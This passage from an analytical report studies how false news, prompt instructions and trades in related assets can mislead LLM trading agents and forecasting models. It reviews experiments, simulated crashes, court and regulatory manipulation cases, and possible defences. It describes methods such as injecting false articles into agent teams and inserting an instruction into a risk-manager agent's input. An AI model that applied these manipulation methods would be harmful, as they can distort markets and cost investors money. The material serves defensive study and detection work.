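A team of agents could in principle catch a false report that a single agent would believe. Wang and Saxena tested three kinds of team on eight stocks, with one false item of each type. A single agent changed its action in 75 percent of runs. The rate was 74 percent when three analysts debated for two rounds before a trader decided, 28 percent when a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, which then reported to the trader, and 9 percent when three analysts reported separately to another agent that combined their views for the trader.

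In the debate, the analysts repeated the false news to one another, and the trader seems to have treated their agreement as confirmation. When the analysts reported separately, the trader received a cautious summary that weighed the news against other evidence. The false news still appeared in an analyst's work in every run, so this defence worked by making the trader less likely to act.

That reluctance might be a problem when the news is true. Wang and Saxena found that the team traded as often as the single agent on an ordinary day, but the single agent chose to trade only one of the eight stocks that day. They did not test the team on genuine breaking news, so a team that ignored every surprising report would also have scored well.

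Na and colleagues found that whether a single decision-maker or a vote better resists false news depends on the trade the attacker wants. Their trading system had three analyst agents, which read prices, news and social media. With GPT-4.1, false articles meant to cause a sale worked on 5.6 percent of days when one agent combined the analysts' reports and on 0.7 percent when the analysts voted. False articles meant to cause a purchase worked on 23.6 percent of days with the single decision-maker and on 44.2 percent with the vote.

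A majority vote protects the team from one misled analyst only if the other two agree with each other. If a false article leads the news analyst to vote to buy, the attack fails when the other two vote to hold, but the false vote completes a majority when one of them already favored buying. At least one honest analyst already favored buying on 44.6 percent of the days in question, almost exactly the share on which the attack worked. When the attacker misled two of the three analysts, the success rate rose to 69 percent.

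The results also depend on the model. With the Chinese model Qwen3, false articles meant to cause a purchase worked on 67 percent of days even when a single agent combined the reports. That structure is fairly similar to Wang and Saxena's best one, so a firm probably cannot count on their 9 percent with another model. Sua and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), which traced false social-media posts through teams of agents. According to Wang and Saxena, that study found that a well-chosen structure and suitable instructions for the coordinating agent reduced the effect.

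An attacker with access inside the system can manipulate its decisions much more easily. Na and colleagues got the decision they wanted at least 95 percent of the time by adding an instruction to the input of the risk manager, which made the final decision, whereas falsifying 80 percent of the news worked on about 31 percent of days.

### Changed trades and lost money

Changing a trading agent's decisions can have surprisingly little effect on its balance. Wang and Saxena gave their agent $10,000, let it borrow another $10,000, and replayed two months of market data for six stocks. A single false news item changed the final balance by $30 or $125 on average, depending on whether the news was good or bad. A false item every day had a larger effect. Good news left the agent $1,309 richer on average because most of the stocks happened to rise, while bad news cost it $309.

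In the other studies, too, attacks often did little or no financial damage. In Na and colleagues' simulation, the typical successful attack did not change the value of a $100,000 portfolio, often because the agent decided to sell when it owned no shares. Liu, Yu and colleagues' agent earned 23.5 percent without an attack and 22.3 percent under their attack. Three rival attacks raised its return to between 40 and 53 percent.

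An attacker gains some control over other people's orders. Each successful false item led Wang and Saxena's agent to trade about $16,000 of stock. In the earlier cost example, raising the smaller stock's price by 0.5 percent took $1.25 million of purchases, the amount 78 such agents would buy. Raising the large stock's price by the same percentage would take about 35,000 agents.

These orders could also serve as an indirect attack. If a false report led enough agents to buy a related asset, their purchases would change a price that other models use to forecast the target. The attacker would not have to pay for those trades, but would still need to own the target, or have bet against it, to profit. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of attack.

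### Checking where the news came from

No filter that reads only a single news item can reliably tell a false report from a true one, because the same words could be true or false. Wang and Saxena therefore suggest that an agent could act only on announcements the company has digitally signed, wait until an independent source confirms the news, or limit how much it trades on an unconfirmed claim. They did not test any of these measures.

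The limit on trade size is probably the most useful of these, because it reduces the damage from a false report and still lets the agent react to a true one. Waiting for confirmation has a bigger drawback, since real news often starts with one outlet and the price may have moved by the time a second reports it. But reports of arrests and resignations, which fooled agents most often, are also among the easiest to check, because the company can deny them.

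An item's provenance does not prove that it is true. The false Associated Press tweet of 2013 came from the agency's real account, and the fake Emulex press release went out on a genuine wire service. Counting sources can also fail, because one outlet may rely on another. An agent that required reports from two established outlets would have accepted the tariff rumor of April 2025, even though Reuters had relied on CNBC.

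Few designs attempt any of this. In an earlier paper, Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published trading agents and found none that both recorded where a news item came from and looked for a second source.

Records also matter after an attack, because an agent may store a false report and act on it later. Ren and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an altered headline on day one leads to purchases on days three and five. To trace those purchases back to the headline, a firm would need to know what the agent read, what it remembered and which version of the model was running. None of the studies in their survey recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. US banking guidance on the risks of financial models, revised in April 2026, does not cover such agents.

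### Many agents reading the same news

Human traders who read a rumor usually disagree about it, so some buy when others sell. Trading agents may react more alike because many of them use the same public feeds and one of a few language models. A false report that misleads one agent may therefore mislead the rest at about the same time.

Wang and Saxena simulated this in their earlier paper with a thinly traded stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, selling with the probabilities the researchers had measured for the three newer models. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

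A false report of an SEC investigation hardly moved the price without agents. The price fell by 5 percent or more in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents using DeepSeek's answers, in 92 percent with 200 agents, and in all runs with 300. The investors who owned the agents bore the losses, and the price recovered within minutes.

The speed of the selling explains much of the fall. If agents sell 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price has to drop by about $2.50 before the other traders buy as fast as the agents sell. If they sell the same number in four minutes, or 500 a second, it has to drop by about $6.25. In the simulation with 400 agents, who together held 120,000 shares, the price fell by an average of 9.6 percent. The fall was deeper than in this simple calculation because the orders arrived in large, uneven batches and the market became harder to trade in as prices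 swung.

Agents are less likely to cause a crash when they act at different times. When each agent acted at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13 percent of runs, though 600 caused one in 97 percent. Giving the agents different investing styles, or having them sell in several smaller orders, also raised the number needed to cause a crash. In a market ten times deeper, it took about 3,000 agents.

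Three thousand accounts are only 2 percent of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts, but they would all have to own the same thinly traded stock and receive the same report. The 150,000 accounts presumably hold thousands of different stocks, so the simulation shows how such a crash could happen, but not that enough agents are in a position to cause one.

The evidence that real models agree with each other is stronger. Wang and Saxena's earlier paper cites research in which the stock-price predictions of eight language models moved together, and another study in which ten forecasting models in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. For n forecasters with the same correlation ρ between each pair, the usual formula is

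independent equivalents = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

so 1.4 out of ten would imply a correlation of about 0.68. Ross and colleagues, whom the paper also cites, found that simulated traders based on language models mispriced assets together after reading the same misleading commentary, and that more capable models behaved more alike.

Whether agents agree still depends on the news. Luna did not sell on the 2013 tweet, so the tweet had no effect in a simulated market where every agent used Luna's answers. No study has yet measured how closely agents in real brokerage accounts trade together. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" among such agents.

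US exchanges guard against sudden price moves by pausing trading in a large stock when its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. In the simulation, the false report never triggered a pause in 300 runs, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. A rule that stopped the agents from placing orders after a sharp fall, without waiting for the language model, reduced the average drop from 9.6 to 1.1 percent. Automatic selling at a 3 percent loss made the drop much worse, because each sale pushed other agents past their own loss limits.

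After a crash like this, the order records would show hundreds of ordinary investors who had done nothing wrong selling through their agents. The person who posted the report might not have traded at all. To profit from the crash, that person would have had to bet against the stock beforehand, and that trade would be in the records too.

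## 2012 to 2026: how manipulation through another instrument has been detected

Traders moved the price of one instrument to profit from another long before anyone thought of misleading a forecasting model this way. Regulators' cases against them provide real-world evidence on Liu and colleagues' suggestion that trading in related assets is harder to detect than posting false news. None of the cases shows an attack on a machine-learning forecast. They include only trading that was detected, so they can't show how much similar trading was missed.

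### Stock trades that moved option prices

An option gives its owner the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) a share at a fixed price until a certain date. When the share price rises, puts get cheaper because the right to sell at the fixed price is worth less. Someone who pushes the share price up for a few minutes can therefore buy puts at a discount and sell them at a profit when the price falls back.

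The SEC (2017) accused Avalon, a trading firm in Kyiv, of using this method and its variants more than 600 times between August 2012 and December 2015, making over $7 million. Avalon traded through a New York broker, Lek Securities. The complaint gives an example from October 3, 2014, involving the footwear company Deckers.

| Time | What Avalon did | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 12:56 p.m. | Began buying shares | $94.36 |
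| 1:05 p.m. | Held 32,549 shares and bought puts on 95,100 | $95.14 |
| 1:08 p.m. | Began selling the shares | $94.72 |
| 1:48 p.m. | Finished selling the shares | $93.98 |

Avalon lost $29,707 on the shares and made $54,640 on the puts, a net gain of $24,933. Its share purchases cost about $3.1 million and made up almost 70 percent of all trading in Deckers while it was buying. More than half of the price rise disappeared before Avalon sold any shares. The SEC attributes this partly to market makers, who typically sell a company's shares to protect themselves after selling puts on it.

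FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, contacted Lek within a week of the first such trades and said they might be manipulative, according to the complaint. Lek reviewed the trades and allowed them to continue. Another broker that handled Lek's orders asked Lek to cut Avalon off. In early 2013 the traders moved to a different broker, which flagged their trades within a month, so they went back to Lek and carried on for more than two and a half years. Lek had a reason to tolerate the trades, because Avalon brought it more commissions and fees than any other customer.

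The SEC also accused Avalon of layering, a form of spoofing that uses many fake orders in the same stock. The case therefore allows a rare comparison between direct manipulation and manipulation across stocks and options, by one firm through one broker. Avalon began layering in about December 2010, and the earliest warning about it in the complaint is from July 2012, 19 months later. The trades across stocks and options seem to have attracted attention much sooner. But FINRA may have been quick only because it was already examining Avalon's account, and the complaint may not list every warning.

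In November 2019 a jury found Avalon and its two principals, Nathan Fayyer and Sergey Pustelnik, liable for both schemes. Each must pay $7.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in June 2022, according to the SEC (2022). Lek and its chief executive had settled before the trial. The verdict makes the Avalon case better evidence than any of the forecasting experiments that trades can move a price to where the trader wants it, because the method worked even though other traders were free to respond.

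### How an expert found the pattern

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation*, trial judge Cote described how Neil Pearson, an expert witness for the SEC, searched Avalon's records. He first looked for episodes in which one group of traders had positions or orders in a stock and in its options at the same time, and held nothing overnight. He found 796, which accounted for 95 percent of Avalon's option trading.

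The next step was to check the order of events. An episode of the simplest type fitted the alleged scheme only if the traders opened the option position when their stock position was within 20 percent of its peak, which is when the options would be most mispriced. The option position also had to be mainly a bet on the stock price reversing. With similar rules for more complicated episodes, 636 of the 796 episodes fitted the scheme. Changing the 20 percent limit hardly affected this number.

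Neil Pearson then tested other explanations. On average, prices moved in the direction of Avalon's stock trades and then reversed, which is unusual when real news has caused a move. A search for news on the days of 20 randomly chosen episodes found nothing that would have affected the prices. In 20 random episodes, Avalon's option trades brought in $224,231, but they would have lost $411,429 if the traders had opened the positions at the prices before the stock trades.

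While building its stock positions, Avalon accounted for about half of all trading in the stock, but for under 3 percent of the whole day's trading. It would have looked like a fairly ordinary customer in daily totals, so surveillance has to examine trades minute by minute to find this kind of pattern.

The defense's experts criticized how the SEC's experts had selected episodes. David Ross argued that Neil Pearson had looked only at cases where Avalon traded both stock and options. The other SEC expert's rules flagged 675,504 cases as layering, but Ross objected that they used ratios that appear in no law or academic article. He also said that FINRA's own reports for seven months of 2016 had flagged only a fifth as many cases as the expert found. Cote allowed both of the SEC's experts to testify, but the disagreement over layering shows that the number of suspicious trades can depend heavily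 on the thresholds an analyst chooses.

### India's case against Jane Street

The largest case of this kind is still undecided. On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks. SEBI's interim order, which the National Stock Exchange of India circulated as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), contains allegations and preliminary conclusions. Jane Street denies them.

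The alleged method resembles Avalon's on a far larger scale. It relies on the options market being much larger than the market for the stocks in the index. On January 17, 2024, a day when some Bank Nifty options expired, trading in the options was worth 353 times as much as trading in the 12 stocks, after adjusting for how strongly the options respond to the index. About 1.6 million participants traded the options, while 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank stocks. A purchase big enough to affect the stocks could therefore influence the prices of options that far more people traded.

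SEBI alleges that Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees (over $500 million) of bank stocks and futures that morning. Futures are contracts to trade at a set price on a later date, and their prices normally follow those of the stocks. Jane Street accounted for 15 to 25 percent of all trading in most of the stocks. It also built option positions, 7.3 times as large as its purchases, that would gain if the index fell. In the afternoon it sold the stocks and futures at a loss. It made a profit of 7.3 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options that day.

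SEBI says Jane Street used this strategy on 15 days. On three other days, it allegedly traded heavily near the close, when the index level determines what expiring options pay. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the 18 days fell between January 2023 and March 2025, and SEBI ordered the firm to deposit 48.4 billion rupees of alleged unlawful gains.

Some of SEBI's evidence against Jane Street is weaker than it looks. To measure the firm's effect on prices, SEBI subtracted the price of the previous trade in the market from the price of each Jane Street trade, then added up the differences. By this measure, Jane Street pushed ICICI Bank's shares up by 1,653 rupees in about two hours while everyone else pushed them down by 1,659, although a share cost only about 990 rupees. The total shows that Jane Street often paid more than the last price, but not what the price would have been without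 those purchases, because it counts each small rise in full even if the next trade reversed it.

SEBI ranked Jane Street's trading days by profit on Bank Nifty options, took the 30 best, and examined the 19 of those on which options expired. This selection is another problem, because almost any strategy looks successful on its best days. SEBI acknowledges that profits alone prove nothing and says its conclusions rest on the trading patterns.

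### Jane Street's defence

Jane Street says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). This strategy means buying whichever is cheaper, the index's stocks or an equivalent position in its options or futures, and selling the other. That would explain why the firm bought stocks while betting against the index. But the two sides of an arbitrage are normally the same size, so the firm would still have to explain why its option positions were 7.3 times as large.

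Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm's lawyer also told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that the stocks had risen when Jane Street sold them. If this happened often, it would weaken the claim that the firm controlled the index. The firm could still have tried to control it, since other traders' buying can outweigh even a very large firm's sales.

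In its defence, Jane Street says that a National Stock Exchange report from November 2024 and a report by SEBI's own surveillance department from December 2024 found no evidence of manipulation. According to the firm, both reports covered January 2023 to April 2024 (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*), a period that includes January 17, 2024, the main example in SEBI's order. If Jane Street has described the reports accurately, trained investigators with access to order records disagreed about some of the same trades.

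SEBI began looking into Jane Street in April 2024 after newspapers covered a lawsuit in which the firm accused others of using its secret strategy for trading Indian options, so surveillance did not start this case either. Jane Street denies manipulating the market. If SEBI's allegations are true, the manipulation had gone on for more than a year before SEBI began looking, in one of India's most closely followed indexes, which would support the view that manipulation through related instruments is hard to detect.

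SEBI lifted its trading ban in July 2025 after Jane Street deposited the money, and the National Stock Exchange of India told its members that exchanges would closely monitor the firm. Jane Street has chosen not to trade in India until it clears its name. On December 9, 2026, the tribunal ordered SEBI to give the firm more documents, according to VCCircle's *SAT asks SEBI to share more documents with Jane Street in manipulation* (2026). The tribunal has not ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the market.

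### Futures trades and waiting option orders

In September 2026 SEBI acted against two much smaller firms, the broker Prrsaar Sampada and a related company called Chaubara Eats. SEBI alleges that they placed large option orders above and below the market price, then alternately bought and sold futures on the same stock, moving its price up and down until other traders accepted the option orders at prices that suited the firms. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that the case covers 23 stocks between December 2025 and June 2026. SEBI ordered the firms and four people to deposit 281 million rupees (about $2.9 million). It issued this interim order before hearing their side, so these are also only allegations.

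This case resembles an attack on a forecast more closely than the others do. Many option traders use software that updates its prices whenever the stock or future moves, so pushing the futures price could automatically change option prices. Such software usually works from a known formula, whereas a forecasting model has to learn from past data how prices are related. It is unclear from the report whether programs accepted the two firms' orders.

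Surveillance flagged this trading much faster than in the Jane Street case. The exchange and SEBI received alerts because Prrsaar made unusually large profits on stock options while losing money on futures on the same stocks. The exchange questioned Prrsaar in February and March 2026, two to three months after the alleged conduct began, and Prrsaar stopped trading for itself. SEBI and the exchange later found a similar pattern at Chaubara.

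### What surveillance has to see

In all these cases, investigators had to connect trades that looked unremarkable separately, so they first had to know which accounts belonged together. SEBI first identified Jane Street's Indian companies by the internet domain they gave when opening their accounts. Avalon's traders used accounts in another firm's name for a while, and Chaubara's trades were discovered only after the exchange questioned Prrsaar. Hofweber and colleagues' idea of having a different person manipulate each stock would make these connections harder to find.

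Investigators also need records from every exchange. In July 2013 Bats, a US exchange, told Lek that it had seen 1,700 instances of layering by Avalon in two days. Lek responded by sending Avalon's orders to other exchanges, according to the SEC's complaint. Bats couldn't follow the orders there, so only an organization that received data from all the exchanges could see the whole pattern.

Then they have to find a position that gains from the price move. With options this is fairly easy, because everyone knows which options belong to which stock. The New Indian Express counts about 211 Indian stocks with futures and options, so a program comparing each stock's futures with its own options would make about 211 comparisons. A forecasting model could link any of these stocks to any other, which gives 22,155 possible pairs, and the firm that owns the model keeps the links secret.

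Searching for accounts that lose money on one stock and make money on another wouldn't help much to identify manipulators, because it would flag most people who own two stocks. Repetition would be more revealing. An account that bought B heavily, traded A a few minutes later and sold B at a loss would look odd if it did this 600 times. Doing it twice probably wouldn't attract attention, and neither would an attacker who wanted to cause harm and held no position in A.

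Finally, investigators need evidence of intent. For the layering scheme, it came from Avalon's emails, in which Fayyer advertised the firm as one of the "very few places that still allow layering." For the trades across stocks and options, the SEC relied largely on the fact that they made no sense without the option profits. An attacker who wanted to mislead a forecasting model would probably have built a stand-in model and used it to calculate which stocks to buy. The model and calculations would be strong evidence if investigators got as far as searching the attacker's computers.

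### The rules in the United States and the EU

American law has no special offence of misleading a forecasting model, but it bans manipulation broadly. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act prohibits a series of trades that moves a security's price in order to induce others to buy or sell that same security. An attacker who buys one stock so that a model's users will buy another doesn't fit this wording neatly. A regulator would more likely rely on Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5, which prohibit manipulation and deception more generally.

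Proving intent would be the main difficulty. In the Avalon appeal, *SEC v. Vali Mgmt. Partners* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit approved a jury instruction that intent is sometimes all that separates legitimate trading from manipulation. The court also said it had not required proof that trades created an artificial price. An attacker could therefore be liable even if the attack failed, although the order does not bind later courts. Ordinary business reasons may not protect a trader. Quinn Emanuel's *Is Hedging Market Manipulation?* (2021) discusses a ruling that trades made to reduce risk can be manipulation if the trader designed them to move a price.

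The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 puts more weight on effects. It covers trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about an instrument's supply, demand or price, and it generally does not require intent. A supplementary regulation from 2016 lists cross-product manipulation as an example, which means trading in one instrument to improperly influence the price of a related one. Exchanges and brokers must report suspicious orders.

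A share and its options are the usual example of related instruments. It is less certain that two companies' shares count as related just because someone's private model links them, but the general definition seems wide enough to cover an attack through either.

### False articles about soda ash

Investigators in China traced a text-based scheme to a private investor who had used AI to write false articles about a producer of soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. The securities regulator in Sichuan province announced a penalty against the investor on August 3, 2026 (金融界, *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚*, 2026, news report in Chinese).

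On November 28, 2023, the investor posted four articles claiming that a boiler failure would halt production for at least six months. Two days later, the investor posted 13 more, saying that an earthquake had damaged the company's factory. Readers opened the articles about 8,800 times in total, counting each batch through the day after it was posted. The investor traded soda ash futures during this period and made 85,000 yuan, roughly $12,000. The regulator confiscated the profit and fined the investor 400,000 yuan.

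Readers did much of the detecting. Some asked the company about the claims on a stock exchange website, and at least one reported the articles to the regulator's hotline. The company's lawyers then sent the investor a letter. The company could check the claims immediately because they were factual and concerned a real factory, but nobody can contradict a purchase of shares in the same way.

The investor argued that the articles had not affected the market and that the trading profit was unrelated to them. The regulator rejected both arguments and treated all profits from futures trades in that period as illegal. The case therefore doesn't show that the articles moved the price, or that any program read them.

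Others were caught despite making very little money. In May 2026 the Beijing regulator fined two people 200,000 and 250,000 yuan for spreading a false story about a listed company's chip orders. They had made 120 and 174 yuan respectively. One of them said AI had written the text, but the regulator did not accept this as an excuse.

These cases involved people in China posting on Chinese platforms, within reach of the authorities. A regulator would have much more trouble with someone who posted from a throwaway account abroad. The regulator would probably have to start from unusual trading around the time of the post, and might find nothing if the poster had not traded.

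### Comparing the routes

The table compares the three routes into a forecasting model under each of the three meanings of detection. The entries for related assets combine evidence from options and futures with reasoning about forecasts.

| Route | Can a data filter flag it? | Would a person reading the data notice? | Can investigators find who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Sometimes. Near-copies and hidden words are easy to find, but a plausible false report is not. | Often, if the wording is odd. The named company can deny a false claim. | Easily if the account has a known owner. With an anonymous account, they may need to find a suspicious trade. |
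| Direct tampering | An edited price differs from other copies of the data. Real orders do not. | Probably not, if the change is very small. | Orders lead to an account in the target stock. An edited feed requires a computer investigation. |
| Related assets | The target's data are unchanged and the related price is real. A filter can only ask whether the move is unusual. | Probably not. It looks like any other price move. | Orders lead to an account, but investigators have to connect two instruments and show intent. |

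Manipulation through trades in related assets is clearly harder for filters and human readers to catch than manipulation through text. Provenance checks can help with news, but for a related asset they would only confirm that it really traded at the reported price. Investment firms also buy one stock and sell another every day for legitimate reasons, so an attacker who gets caught can claim to have been doing the same. The dispute over index arbitrage in India shows how long it can take to test such a claim.

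The advantage is less certain when trying to identify the culprit. An anonymous post may never be traced to its author, but anyone who trades B has to risk money through a broker that normally knows who its customers are. Both kinds of attacker also need a position in the target to profit, so a person who manipulates B has two sets of trades to explain instead of one, and the records show how closely one followed the other.

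### What a firm could check itself

A firm that uses a forecasting model usually can't see who placed an order, so it has to judge a related asset by its price and trading volume. One simple check is whether the asset has moved away from its peers:

g = (r_B − r_P) / s

where r_B is B's return, r_P is the average return of similar stocks over the same period, and s is the usual size of the gap between them. Suppose an attacker pushes B up by 0.5 percent while its peers stay still, and the gap typically varies by 1.5 percentage points over a day. Measured over the day, g is only 0.33, which nobody would notice. Over ten minutes the usual gap is about 0.24 points, so g is 2.1 and the same push looks more suspicious.

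A gap this large still isn't unusual enough to identify an attack. If gaps follow a normal distribution, about 3.7 percent of ordinary ten-minute gaps are at least this large. A firm that checked 50 related assets in each of the 39 ten-minute periods of a US trading day would get about 73 false alarms a day. Raising the limit from 2.1 to 4 standard deviations would reduce this to about one every eight days, but would miss the 0.5 percent push. Real prices make large jumps more often than a normal distribution predicts, so either limit would produce more false alarms than these estimates.

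Ignoring every asset that triggered an alarm would also remove some of the model's best information. This check would have flagged Callaway's fall in 2001, which was useful for forecasting Coastcast because it came from news about one company.

The firm could reduce alarms by keeping only those that would change a trade. In the earlier four-stock example, where a push in B triggered a purchase of A, replacing B's return with that of peers that had not moved would cut the forecast from +0.18 to +0.02 percent and prevent the purchase. When a trade depends on one stock like this, the firm could look for news about that stock, buy less of the target, or wait a few minutes to see whether the price falls back.

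Waiting would have helped against a push like the one in Deckers, which lost more than half of its effect in a little over three minutes. It would help much less against a slower buyer. It would also do little for a firm whose model forecasts returns only one minute ahead, as Chinco and colleagues' did, because the forecast would expire before the check was finished.
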